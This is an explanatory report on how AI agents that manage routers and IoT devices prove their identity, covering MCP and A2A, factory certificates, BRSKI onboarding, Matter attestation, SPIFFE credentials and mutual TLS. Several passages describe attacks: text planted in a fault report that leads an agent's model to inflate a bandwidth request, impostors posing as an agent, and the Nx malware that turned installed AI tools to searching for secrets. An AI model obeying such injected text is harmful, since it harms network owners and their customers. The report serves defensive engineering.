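# Verifying the identity of AI agents that manage network infrastructure and IoT devices

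## What are AI agents that manage routers and IoT devices, and why must they prove who they are?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or other programs until it has finished a task. Telecoms operators and equipment makers are starting to use agents inside networks, for example to find out why a link has slowed down or to change a router's settings. The equipment includes the routers, switches and base stations that carry traffic, and also the "Internet of Things" (IoT), which consists of sensors, meters, cameras and machines with a network connection. An impostor with this kind of access can do a lot of damage, so whoever receives an agent's requests needs a way to check its identity. Networks have long needed such checks for people and ordinary software, but agents make them harder, partly because they choose their own steps and partly because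 they increasingly take requests from agents that another organisation built.

### How an agent works, and what it talks to

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop an agent runs. It is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and an IETF working group adopted it in September 2026. A person, a scheduled job or another agent sends the agent a request. The agent passes the request to a language model, along with descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model's output specifies a tool to call. The agent calls it, adds the result to the model's input and repeats the process until the model's output or rules in the agent's program end the task.

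The program, not the model, makes the network connections and holds the keys. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never have access to those keys, because text that an attacker plants in its input (a "prompt injection") could lead it to disclose them. An agent's identity therefore belongs to the running program, which engineers call a workload, so two agents that use the same model have separate identities.

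The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI agent to tools and data. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, a developer puts a data source behind an MCP server, and an AI application connects to it as a client. *When NETCONF Is Not Enough* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) sketches an MCP tool that sets the MTU, the largest packet an interface will send, on a whole group of devices. An engineer types a request to raise the MTU to 9000 on all the core switches in Beijing, the model supplies the group name and the number, and the server makes the change. With NETCONF, the established protocol for configuring network equipment, someone has to write the same change in XML with every field name exactly right.

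The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents with one another. The Agentic AI Foundation summarizes it using a few objects. An Agent Card is a file listing the agent's name, skills, address and accepted login methods. A Task is the unit of work, agents exchange Messages about it, and an Artifact is what the task produces. The protocol assumes that agents are opaque to each other, so neither side sees the other's model, tools, memory or plan. This suits companies that want to keep these private, but it also means that the receiving side can't judge an unfamiliar agent by its internals.

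Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Applicability of A2A Protocol for Network Management Agents*, explain when a network needs MCP and when it needs A2A. A tool performs one defined function, usually keeps no memory of earlier calls and responds only when called. An agent keeps track of a task over hours, can propose an alternative when it cannot meet a request, and can send reports unprompted. One network may well use both protocols. A controller's agent might use MCP to reach an old router through a NETCONF interface wrapped as a tool, and A2A to give a goal to a newer router that has its own agent.

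### Service, controller and device

*Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (Lopez, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), by seven engineers at Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Huawei and Nokia, places these agents at three levels. At the service level, an agent would work within the orchestrator, the software that turns a customer's order into jobs for particular networks. At the network level, agents would work within a controller, which configures the equipment in all or part of one network. At the lowest level, the "network element", the agent would run on the router itself, perhaps with a small language model on board.

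In the worked example, a user asks for a video meeting with 100 participants and top-secret security. The orchestrator converts the request into structured data and sends the controller two jobs, telling one agent there to guarantee at least 100 megabits per second and another to switch on encryption. The controller changes the device settings and reports back. Repairs follow a looser pattern. When an alert shows that a link has degraded, a supervising agent at the controller calls a diagnosis agent, then an agent that moves traffic to another path, then one that measures whether the service has recovered. If it has not, the supervisor returns to the diagnosis step with new constraints.

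Yan and Zhang, who work for the equipment maker ZTE, describe agents at the device level. An agent on the router's own hardware gets the fastest access to the router's state. When a link fails, it can reroute traffic within milliseconds under a policy the controller set beforehand, and tell the controller afterwards. However, it has to share limited computing power with the router's other tasks. The agent can instead run on a neighbouring machine and manage the device from outside. This adds delay but works with old equipment, and it is probably more realistic for a cheap sensor or meter that could never run a language model.

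Both texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anybody may submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. They show what engineers at large operators and suppliers want to build, not what is already running. Still, practice is moving the same way. TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and their suppliers, writes in *Agent Fabric* that operators are deploying agents across all operational layers but cannot yet trust them in production, partly because they can't prove what an agent did. TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* quotes one operator that uses MCP servers in production, while Vodafone is trialling small, narrow agents that cooperate over A2A and has found that larger agents lose track of the task.

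### What Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone tried

Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone led a TM Forum proof of concept, *Trusted agentic AI for access management*, with the software firms Tallence, Celfocus and GIP Exyr, and showed it in Copenhagen in June 2026. It addressed the slow process of updating access rights. When a law or a customer contract changes, somebody has to work out who may now see or change what, and then update systems from many vendors to match.

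In the trial, an AI agent read the legal text and proposed new access rules. According to TM Forum's *If you can't prove it, you can't sell it*, the proposals went to an identity management layer, a single checkpoint for every request from a person or an agent, which first simulated them. A human then had to approve any high-risk change, and the agent could not apply rules itself. In one scenario, the new rule allowed only users based in the EU to see sensitive performance figures from the German network. The layer then blocked everyone else, even if their job had previously given them access.

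Vodafone's Steffen Krippner told TelcoTitans that the agent did the work within a day, while an engineer used to need several weeks to coordinate it across vendors. The team estimates that the agent cuts the time from a legal change to an enforced rule by more than 90%. Vodafone plans to skip the usual pilot and go straight to a full project.

The trial is good evidence that an agent can take over the slow reading and drafting. It is weaker evidence about agents that run networks, because this agent wrote access policy and did not configure routers. The most useful lesson for identity comes from the checkpoint, which logged who made each request, in what role, for which resource, and which policy justified the decision. It can do this only if it can tell agents apart from each other and from people.

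### One operator's agent asks another's for bandwidth

The trial also had a single identity layer governing every request, an advantage that will often be missing. Lopez and colleagues describe the harder case, in which an agent that manages one operator's domain negotiates bandwidth directly with another operator's agent, with no coordinator above them. The rest of this report uses a version of that case.

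Operator A has sold a customer a connection that must cross operator B's network. A's network agent sends B's network agent an A2A message asking it to reserve, say, 200 megabits per second across B's routers until midnight. If B's agent agrees, B's controller reconfigures the routers. A request from another company has then changed equipment that B owns and B's other customers depend on.

Before that happens, B needs answers to four questions. Is this software A's network agent or another program using its name? Which organisation runs it and is responsible if something goes wrong? Does it act for A's operations team, A's customer, or only itself? Is it allowed this amount of bandwidth on these routers at this hour?

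The network address on the message answers none of these questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Communication Networks* that an agent may run across several devices, move between data centres, and act for different people under different authority. An address identifies a place in the network, and the same agent may send from a different address an hour later.

Official guidance has only begun to cover this case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans by NIST, the US standards agency, for a project on agent identity. The first stage would cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the owner can see and control them, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. A and B presumably have a contract, so A is hardly an unknown source to B. But until B checks who sent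 a message, it can't tell whether the message came from A or from someone using A's name.

### What a wrong answer costs

When agents manage routers, an impostor can cause an outage. Suppose it poses as A's agent and reserves capacity on link after link until B's own customers have none. The impostor doesn't need to break into a router, because B's agent makes the reservations. Lopez and colleagues list high-risk operations first among the difficulties of A2A in network management, because a bad one can cause a large-scale network outage.

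The trouble with IoT fleets is that one command can reach many devices. The MTU tool that Zeng and colleagues sketch takes the name of a device group and changes every device in it with one call. A similar tool for electricity meters or security cameras would be as useful to an attacker as to an operator. If meters accept commands from a controller, and the controller accepts commands from an agent, then an attacker who impersonates the agent can reach every meter at once.

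Sensitive data raises a different problem, because an operator can restore a router's old settings but cannot undo the copying of a file. Operators hold records on millions of subscribers, and some IoT devices produce camera feeds. Li and colleagues give the example of a personal agent that asks a cloud service for private records. The request could come from the user, an agent with the user's permission, or a program imitating that agent, and the service has to tell these apart before it answers.

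### Names, proofs and permissions

People often use "identity" for several things that B has to keep apart. An identifier is a unique name, such as `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent`, which follows SPIFFE, a widely used standard for naming software. The name alone proves nothing, since anyone can type it. A credential is what the agent presents to show that the name is its own. Authentication means checking that credential, which addresses B's first question and, if B knows who issued the credential, the second.

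The third question is about delegation, which means that a person, a system or another agent has given the agent some limited authority. Kasselman and colleagues want the record of a request to name both the agent and the party it acts for, so that an auditor can later see both. The fourth question is about authorization, which B decides for itself. B may be certain that it is dealing with A's real agent, acting for A's real customer, and still refuse because the link is full.

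The checks use public-key cryptography. Software generates two linked keys, a private key that the agent keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the agent computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The receiver runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. The check fails if someone changes 200 megabits to 2,000 in transit.

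A valid signature shows that the sender holds a certain key, but not whose key it is. A certificate links the key to its owner. It is a file that contains the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry date, and an issuing authority signs it with its own key. If B already trusts A's issuing authority, B can verify the certificate and learn that the public key belongs to A's network agent. Certificates are not secret, so an impostor could present a copy of A's. B therefore also needs proof that the sender holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, a version of the encryption that protects web traffic, both ends present certificates and prove they hold the private keys by signing data from that particular connection. Yan and Zhang strongly recommend mutual TLS between controller agents and device agents.

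Many agents use a weaker credential, a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The simplest kind is an API key, a long string that a service accepts like a password. Some bearer tokens carry the issuer's signature, which shows that the token is genuine but not who is presenting it. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they are typically long-lived and hard to replace. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, adds that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that people commonly let an agent use their login. If an engineer at A did that, B's records would show the engineer reserving the bandwidth, and B could not tell that an agent had done it.

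The stronger alternative is proof of possession. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and the sender must sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. An attacker could still record a signed request and resend it, so the signed part usually includes the intended recipient, a unique number and a short expiry time, and B's agent rejects any number it has already received.

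## How do routers and IoT devices prove their own identity and check who is giving orders?

When B's agent agrees to reserve 200 megabits per second, a router has to make the change. B needs to verify that the machine receiving the order is a router it bought, and the router needs to verify that the order came from B. Most of these checks predate AI agents, which now rely on them whenever they access a device.

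### The certificate from the factory

A new router holds no information about its future owner, so its first identity has to come from its manufacturer. Under the IEEE standard 802.1AR, the manufacturer stores a private key in the router on the production line, along with a certificate that ties the matching public key to the router's serial number. The key and certificate form the Initial Device Identifier (IDevID), which the device protects from modification, according to IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2018). Manufacturers often use a separate security chip, which signs data on request but never releases the private key.

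An IDevID can contain only what the manufacturer knows when it makes the device, so it cannot include the device's eventual network name or address, as Pfaff points out in *Secure Device Identity Profile*. 802.1AR therefore provides for another credential, the Locally Significant Device Identifier (LDevID), which the owner's certificate authority can issue with those details. B's router would present its IDevID when it first joins the network and its LDevID afterwards.

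Manufacturers share no common certificate authority. Each can create its own root certificate, so B has to load the root of every maker it buys from, and it can shut out a maker by omitting that maker's root. The scheme also extends beyond routers. The OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a widely used specification for factory machinery, requires an IDevID in every device it covers.

### Joining the owner's network

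B can use the IDevID to identify the router, but the router cannot use it to check whether B is its owner. Without some further check, a new router may accept configuration from whoever reaches it first. *A Voucher Artifact for Onboarding Protocols* (Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual workarounds, such as a default password, a cable or Bluetooth connection, or a QR code in the packaging. These are either insecure or need someone careful on site, which gets expensive. In one evaluation the paper cites, professional surveillance cameras cost $500 on average, and installation by networking and security experts cost more than $1,000. Simple installation by non-experts cost less than $500, but it put the cameras on a building network that might already have contained malware.

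Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues specify a way to do without the expert in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 8995. Besides the new router, it needs a registrar, which is B's server for deciding which devices may join, and a signing service that the manufacturer runs, called the MASA (Manufacturer Authorized Signing Authority). An installer plugs in the router, and the rest happens without human help:

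1. The router finds a neighbouring device that already belongs to B's network. The neighbour relays traffic between the router and the registrar, and the router usually has no other connectivity yet.
2. The router opens a TLS connection to the registrar and presents its IDevID. The registrar presents a certificate too, but the router has no means of checking it, so it accepts it provisionally.
3. The router signs a "voucher request" containing its serial number, a random number (a nonce) and a copy of the registrar's certificate.
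4. The registrar checks that B wants this device. It then signs a request of its own, encloses the router's, and sends both to the MASA, whose web address is normally in the IDevID.
5. The MASA decides whether to accept B's claim to the router, logs it, and returns a signed voucher.
6. The registrar may examine the voucher, and then forwards it unchanged. It can also read the manufacturer's log of earlier claims to the same device and refuse to go on if it finds a stranger there.
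7. The router verifies the voucher, and if everything matches it treats the connection as trusted. It can then ask B's certificate authority for an LDevID.

So the manufacturer vouches for the owner to the device. A typical voucher contains only the router's serial number, the nonce from its request, a certificate that represents B, and an "assertion" giving the basis on which the MASA issued the voucher. The router checks the MASA's signature with a manufacturer's key already in its firmware. It then compares the serial number and nonce with its own, and confirms that the registrar's certificate leads back to the one in the voucher. Many devices don't know the time when they first start, so they can't judge whether a voucher has expired, but the nonce lets them tell whether it answers the request they have just sent.

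How much the voucher proves depends on its assertion. "Verified" means the MASA has confirmed that B owns the router, for instance from sales records. "Logged" means the MASA may have signed the voucher for whichever registrar requested it and only recorded the event. An attacker who got to the router first could obtain a valid voucher this way, and B would find out only by reading the log. Pritikin and colleagues leave the choice to manufacturers, noting that the logistics behind a $100 home router differ greatly from those behind a $100,000 core router. A verified voucher seems worth the extra effort for a router that B's agents will reconfigure on behalf of other companies.

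The manufacturer also stays involved after the sale. If B resells the router, the manufacturer has to authorise the transfer before the buyer can bring it into a network this way. If the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody can sign new vouchers. An owner can prepare for this by obtaining a long-lived voucher without a nonce, which also works on sites with no internet connection. Watsen and colleagues call this a compromise, because the router can no longer distinguish a fresh voucher from an old one.

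### What a smart home checks when it adds a bulb

Consumer devices need something simpler, since no household runs a registrar. Matter, a smart-home standard, focuses on showing the buyer's controller, such as a phone or home hub, that a device is a genuine product. *Attestation*, from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, describes the documents each device carries. Each device has its own Device Attestation Certificate, which names the manufacturer and product model. The controller checks that certificate against an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate against a root certificate. The Alliance lists the acceptable roots in a shared database, the Distributed Compliance Ledger. A separate file signed by the Alliance, the Certification Declaration, states that the model passed Matter's compliance tests.

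To add a light bulb, the controller sends it 32 random bytes. The bulb returns them together with the Certification Declaration, under a signature from its attestation key. The controller then checks that:

- the certificates lead from the bulb to an accepted root, and no authority has revoked them;
- the manufacturer's number is the same in the bulb's certificate and the intermediate one;
- the signature is valid and covers the 32 bytes it sent;
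- the Alliance really signed the Certification Declaration, and its manufacturer and model match the bulb's certificate and what the bulb reports about itself;
- the firmware's fingerprint appears in the ledger, if the bulb supplies one and the controller supports the check.

A thief who extracts the private key from a real bulb could imitate that bulb, so revocation matters. Controllers can now fetch revocation lists in small parts, because a single list becomes unwieldy as the number of certified devices grows, according to *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, the Alliance's announcement of the June 2026 release.

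Matter has no equivalent of the MASA to identify a bulb's owner. An unclaimed bulb accepts a controller that has its setup code, which the buyer usually scans from a label. Anyone with the code can therefore claim the bulb, much as with a bearer token. That is a sensible tradeoff in a living room, but it would be a poor way to install 100,000 electricity meters.

### Checking what software a device is running

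A router's factory certificate, its IDevID, stays valid even if somebody replaces the router's software. Watsen and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker gets a new device to join a network they control, compromises its software, and then lets it join the victim's network with its authentic certificate. The certificate doesn't reveal the compromise, but a log of earlier claims to the device may show that it had joined another network first.

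Remote attestation addresses this by having the device supply signed evidence of its software. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, divides the work among an attester, a verifier and a relying party. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier compares it with known good values, which typically come from the manufacturer, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for instance, whether to let the router carry customer traffic. Without a separate verifier, B's controller would need to know the correct fingerprint of every firmware version from every vendor.

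The evidence often comes from "measured boot". Each piece of software computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the next piece before starting it, and passes the fingerprint to a security chip. The chip doesn't simply store the value. It has a register *r*, which starts at zero, and updates it for each new measurement *m*:

*r* ← H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so malicious code that loads late can't erase the record of its own loading. When the verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs it together with *r*. The verifier repeats the calculation with the measurements it expects and checks whether the result equals *r*.

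RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the verifier's result. In the "passport" model, the router gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who needs it. In the "background check" model, the router gives its evidence to the relying party, which asks the verifier to check it. The passport model is convenient when many parties need the result, but the result may be out of date by the time they see it.

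Attestation depends on what is measured, so it can show that a router started the vendor's firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into the router since. Matter's procedure is a limited version in which the controller is both verifier and relying party. Because the firmware fingerprint is optional in Matter, the controller reliably learns only the make of the device, not its current state.

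### How a router checks its manager

Once the router belongs to B's network, a controller has to configure it. In NETCONF, the controller connects to the router as a client. The router must authenticate the client before the session starts, and authentication must give it a username whose permissions it knows.

The connection usually runs over SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. The controller proves its identity with a password or, better, a private key, and the router uses the SSH login name as the NETCONF username. *NETCONF over TLS* (Badra, 2015, RFC 7589) describes the alternative, mutual TLS. A certificate doesn't necessarily contain a login name, so the router keeps a list that maps certificates to usernames. One entry might map a particular certificate to `controller-b`, while another might accept any certificate from B's authority and take the username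 from a field inside it. The router tries the entries in order until one yields a username, and closes the connection if none does. The controller also checks the router's certificate, so an impostor can't collect B's configuration by posing as a router.

The username then determines what the controller may do. The IETF's access control model for NETCONF, NACM (RFC 8341), assigns usernames to groups and gives each group an ordered list of rules. A rule can permit or deny an operation, such as restarting the router, or reading, creating, changing or deleting part of the configuration. The router applies the first rule that matches a request. For example, `controller-b` might belong to a group whose first rule denies all access to user accounts and whose second rule permits changes to bandwidth reservations. The router would refuse its request to add a user and accept its request to reserve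 200 megabits per second. A request to change a routing policy would match neither rule, so the router would use NACM's defaults, which normally allow reading and forbid writing.

NACM doesn't control who can reach the device over the network. Manufacturer Usage Descriptions (MUD, RFC 8520) do, mainly for IoT devices, which tend to have a few predictable contacts. The manufacturer publishes a file listing the connections a model needs. A camera's file might permit traffic to the manufacturer's update server and the owner's controller. The camera sends the file's web address when it connects, or carries it in its IDevID, where an impostor can't change it. A server on the owner's network fetches the file and turns it into rules for the switch or firewall, which then blocks everything else.

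This leaves an attacker far fewer places to send commands from. But MUD filters traffic by source and destination, so it does not block commands from an attacker who has taken over the controller or the agent that directs it.

### Why a small sensor can't simply do the same

All of this requires a device with enough energy and bandwidth to exchange certificates. Pritikin and colleagues warn that BRSKI in its standard form could congest a low-power radio network or drain the batteries of the devices that relay its traffic, mostly because of the size of the keys and credentials. A mains-powered bulb on Wi-Fi can handle the exchange, but a battery sensor that sends a few tens of bytes several times a day usually can't. The sensor's radio uses far more energy than its cryptography, so the number of bytes exchanged matters most.

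Preuß Mattsson, Palombini and Vučinić (2025) counted those bytes for the IETF in *Comparison of CoAP Security Protocols*. CoAP is a compact protocol for small devices, similar to the web's HTTP. Its conventional protection is DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that may lose packets. EDHOC is a newer protocol for the opening exchange, in which the two sides authenticate each other and agree on a key. The table gives each message's size in bytes.

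| Opening exchange | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLS 1.3, public keys without certificates | 185 | 454 | 255 | 894 |
| DTLS 1.3, one secret shared in advance | 136 | 153 | 56 | 345 |
| EDHOC, signatures, reference to a certificate | 37 | 115 | 90 | 242 |
| EDHOC, signatures, reference to a public key | 37 | 102 | 77 | 216 |
| EDHOC, no signatures, reference to a certificate | 37 | 58 | 33 | 128 |
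| EDHOC, no signatures, reference to a public key | 37 | 45 | 19 | 101 |

EDHOC keeps its messages small by leaving out almost everything except the cryptographic values. Of the 37 bytes in the first message, 32 are a temporary public key. EDHOC also saves space by sending a short reference to a certificate or key instead of the full certificate or key. This works only if the other side already has the certificate or key, or can fetch it.

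The smallest versions also avoid signatures. The sensor generates a temporary private key *x* and sends the public key *X* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The controller does the same with *y* and *Y* = *yG*. Both can compute the same secret, since *xY* = *yX*, but an eavesdropper who sees only *X* and *Y* cannot feasibly do so. The controller also has a long-term private key *r*, and the sensor knows its public key *R* = *rG*. The controller computes *rX*, and the sensor gets the same value by computing *xR*. An impostor without *r* can't compute this value, so the controller can prove its identity with an 8-byte code derived from it instead of a 64-byte signature. The sensor can prove its identity the same way, and the two changes together remove 114 bytes.

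If a radio frame carried 50 bytes, the largest DTLS exchange in the table would need 20 frames and the smallest EDHOC exchange three, ignoring lower-layer headers. CoAP typically adds 18 bytes across EDHOC's three messages, which reduces its advantage somewhat. More compact keys and signatures also bring DTLS down to about 700 bytes. Two of the comparison's three authors helped design EDHOC, but the comparison lists the counts field by field, so anyone can check them.

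After the opening exchange, the OSCORE protocol can protect individual CoAP messages. In the basic case, it adds 13 bytes to a request and 11 to a response, compared with 29 for DTLS 1.2. DTLS 1.3 adds only 11 bytes, however, so size is no longer a strong reason to prefer OSCORE. A better reason is that OSCORE protects a message all the way from the controller to the sensor, while DTLS protection ends at any CoAP relay in between, which must decrypt each message and encrypt it again. With OSCORE, a compromised gateway can drop commands but can't forge one, such as an order to open a valve.

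Vouchers are also getting smaller. The revision by Watsen and colleagues lets a voucher identify the owner by a public key, or a 32-byte hash of one, instead of a whole certificate.

### The router sees an account, not an agent

These steps identify the controller to the router, but not the agent behind it. In the examples that Zeng and colleagues give, agents communicate over A2A, but the device still receives its change as an ordinary NETCONF command. In one example, a monitoring agent rates the threat from a network attack at 9 out of 10, and a controller agent rates the harm from shutting down the affected port at 3. The combined score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, above the threshold of 5, so the agents ask a human, who approves the shutdown. The controller agent then tells the router to shut the port. The router checks the username and the rules before it carries out the command, but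 it doesn't check the ratings or the human's approval.

The router likewise records A's bandwidth request as a reservation made by `controller-b`, and it can't tell this apart from a change that B's own engineer made through the same controller. NACM can't either, because it has one set of rules for `controller-b`. Those rules must permit everything the controller ever needs to do, including many actions that no outside company should be able to trigger.

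Putting an agent on the router helps only slightly. With the mutual TLS that Yan and Zhang recommend, the router could verify that it is dealing with an agent, but it would identify only the nearest one, not A or A's customer. If the device agent instead runs on a neighbouring machine, that machine logs in to the router over NETCONF, and the router again identifies only an account. Smart homes have the same problem. If an AI assistant asks the home hub to unlock a door, the lock authenticates only the hub.

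For now, the checks on who asked and why have to happen at or before the controller. This makes the controller's account very valuable, so B would be wise to keep the account's key away from any agent that reads outside messages.

### When a certificate outlives its algorithm

Routers and meters can stay in service for decades, so 802.1AR has IDevIDs never expire, with a recommended expiry date of the last second of the year 9999. Some manufacturers have used ordinary lifetimes of three years or less, so a router's IDevID could expire before the router was unpacked, leaving it unable to join a network. Pritikin and colleagues recommend that registrars have a setting to ignore the expiry dates on these manufacturers' IDevIDs.

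No one can guarantee that a signature algorithm will stay secure for that long. Most device certificates use RSA or elliptic-curve keys, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for both. An attacker who did this to one device's key could impersonate that device, but breaking the manufacturer's keys would do much more damage. With the key that signs IDevIDs, an attacker could forge identities for any number of fake routers. With the key that signs vouchers, an attacker could claim any router that was still in its box or had been reset to factory settings.

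Devices already in service are easier to move to a stronger algorithm, because they use their LDevID from day to day and the owner can issue a new one, provided the firmware supports the algorithm. Warehouse stock and devices that someone resets or resells are harder to update, because they rely on the factory certificate and the manufacturer's keys in the firmware. BRSKI has no step for replacing those keys. Watsen and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer dropping an algorithm could recall unsold devices, replace their firmware and update their IDevIDs, but they say a protocol that did this without a physical recall would be better. A firmware update over the network might work, but only if it reaches the device before the algorithm protecting the update has weakened too.

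Standards have begun to allow for replacement signature schemes. The new voucher format can carry a key for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although Watsen and colleagues list quantum-safe algorithms for this kind of autonomic network as future work. IEEE began revising 802.1AR in 2025, but its *Secure Device Identity* (2025) describes the work as a maintenance revision. ML-DSA is also a problem for small devices because its smallest standard signature takes 2,420 bytes, nearly three times the whole 894-byte DTLS exchange that was already too much for a battery sensor.

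## How does an AI agent get an identity and prove it?

A router gets its first identity in the factory, but an agent is software that A's operations team may start, move to another data centre and run as five copies within a day. A therefore has to give it an identity while it runs. Kasselman and colleagues describe how in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its four lower layers are a name, a credential, a way of issuing the credential and a way of presenting it. Permissions and monitoring sit above these.

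AIMS combines existing standards and, despite its name, is not a product that anyone can install. The standards are mainly SPIFFE, OAuth (which handles permissions) and the drafts of the IETF working group Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). "We have an assembly gap," one of the six co-authors writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, meaning that the parts existed but nobody had put them together. Kasselman and colleagues presented their text as "a model" in March 2026 and were proposing "best practices" by June. The July version was the last before the WIMSE group adopted the text.

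### A name and a credential

A's agent might get the name `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent`. Here, `operator-a.example` is the trust domain, meaning all the systems whose credentials come from one issuing authority, in this case A's. `/network-agent` is a path that A chooses. AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one such identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions and audit records refer to it.

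The credential ties this name to a public key, either in a certificate or in a Workload Identity Token, a short JSON document with much the same information. Certificates suit TLS, and these tokens suit individual web requests. SPIFFE also has a bearer token that contains no key. Kasselman and colleagues let operators choose, but a bearer token seems a poor choice for reserving bandwidth.

Some older equipment accepts none of these. The agent can then exchange its main credential for one the equipment accepts, such as a temporary login, so the agent doesn't have to store a permanent password for that equipment.

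### What A checks before it issues a certificate

A new program has no credential yet, so how does it show that it deserves one? If A's engineers put a password in its configuration file, the password would become the real credential, and anyone who read the file could get a certificate. SPIRE, the most common implementation of SPIFFE, avoids this by inspecting the program from outside:

1. A helper process runs on each of A's machines. It proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a signature from the machine's security chip.
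2. A's administrators have already registered a rule. It might give the name `network-agent` only to a program on a controller machine that runs under a certain user account, from a software image with a certain fingerprint.
3. The agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, then looks up that process's account and image.
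4. If they match the rule, the helper generates a new key pair and the server signs a certificate for it. The helper passes the certificate and the private key to the agent.
5. The helper repeats this before the certificate expires, with a new key each time.

Kasselman and colleagues call such checks "posture assessment". They don't prescribe any particular check, but suggest requiring several independent ones for risky deployments. A can also use the result to limit an agent instead of rejecting it. For example, A could give an agent on an unpatched machine a certificate that lasts ten minutes, or a different name that B allows only to read data.

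These checks cover the program and its surroundings, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt (the standing instructions in the model's input) and on the model itself, which often runs on another company's servers. If neither is part of the image that SPIRE fingerprints, A could replace both and the agent would still get the same certificate. B learns that A deployed this program under this name, and so knows whom to hold responsible, but this is no evidence that the agent works well.

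AIMS covers the retirement of agents in less detail. Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote several WIMSE drafts, raised this in a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) reproduces in a reply on the group's mailing list. He argued that A should stop issuing certificates to a retired agent and keep its name on record for later investigations. The July text still has only two phases, first issue and renewal. If A gave a retired agent's name to a new program, the two would look like one agent in B's records.

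### How long should a credential last?

A thief who copies the agent's private key and its one-hour certificate can impersonate the agent for at most an hour, and for 30 minutes on average if the theft happens at a random moment. With a key that is replaced every 90 days, the maximum is 90 days and the average is 45.

Short lifetimes also mean that B doesn't need to ask A whether a certificate is still good, because a cancelled agent can't renew. But they only help against a thief who loses access to the machine, since malicious code that stays there can copy every new key as it arrives. Even in an hour, an impostor that sends one request a second can make 3,600 requests.

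Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more work for the issuing authority. If B ran 50,000 device agents and each renewed a one-hour certificate as it expired, the authority would issue 50,000 / 3,600 ≈ 14 certificates a second, or 1.2 million a day. With 90-day certificates it would issue one about every two and a half minutes. In practice SPIRE renews roughly halfway through a certificate's life, which doubles the rate for one-hour certificates to 28 a second. Five-minute certificates would need 167 a second, or 333 with early renewal. All of these rates are feasible because creating one signature takes well under a millisecond.

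Failures matter more than speed. If the issuing authority goes down, the first agents lose their identity after 30 minutes and the last after an hour. With five-minute certificates, B would have two and a half minutes to repair it. This is a particular problem for network agents, because a broken link may cut a router off from the issuing authority just when its agent needs to help fix the link. Device agents may therefore need longer certificates than controller agents. Another option is an issuer with limited authority close to the device, which the WIMSE group plans to work on, according to its charter in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*.

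### Why an API key is a bad identity

An API key has problems besides its lifetime. It contains no name, so B would have to keep its own list of which key belongs to whom, and B could not tell apart two programs using the same key. The agent also has to send the whole key with every request, whereas it never sends a private key.

Keys on disk are easy to steal in bulk. In the 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). The attackers' code also used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

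A's agent also has to log in to the company that runs its language model, and here too an API key is no longer the only option. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) link to instructions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake for "workload identity federation", in which a program exchanges the short-lived credential it already has for a short-lived access token.

### Keeping the key away from the model

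Sheffer's June review had also asked for the AIMS rule that bars the language model from accessing the agent's credentials. The rule protects the key but doesn't prevent its misuse. Planted text in a fault report could lead the model to ask for 2,000 megabits per second instead of 200, and the agent's program would still sign the request. Bu therefore suggests putting the keys behind a separate component that receives narrow requests from the rest of the agent and can refuse them under its own policy. A could set that component to reject any reservation above 500 megabits per second.

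### Proving it over mutual TLS

A's agent now has a name, a key and a certificate. The simplest way to prove its identity to B is mutual TLS, which in the current version works like this:

1. A's agent opens a connection and sends a temporary public key.
2. B's agent replies with its own temporary public key and its certificate, and it asks for A's certificate. It also signs everything the two sides have sent so far, using the private key that matches its certificate.
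3. A's agent checks that B's certificate has not expired, leads back to the root certificate of `operator-b.example` and contains the name it expects, `spiffe://operator-b.example/network-agent`. It then checks the signature.
4. A's agent sends its certificate, with a signature over the whole exchange up to that point.
5. B's agent carries out the same checks on A.

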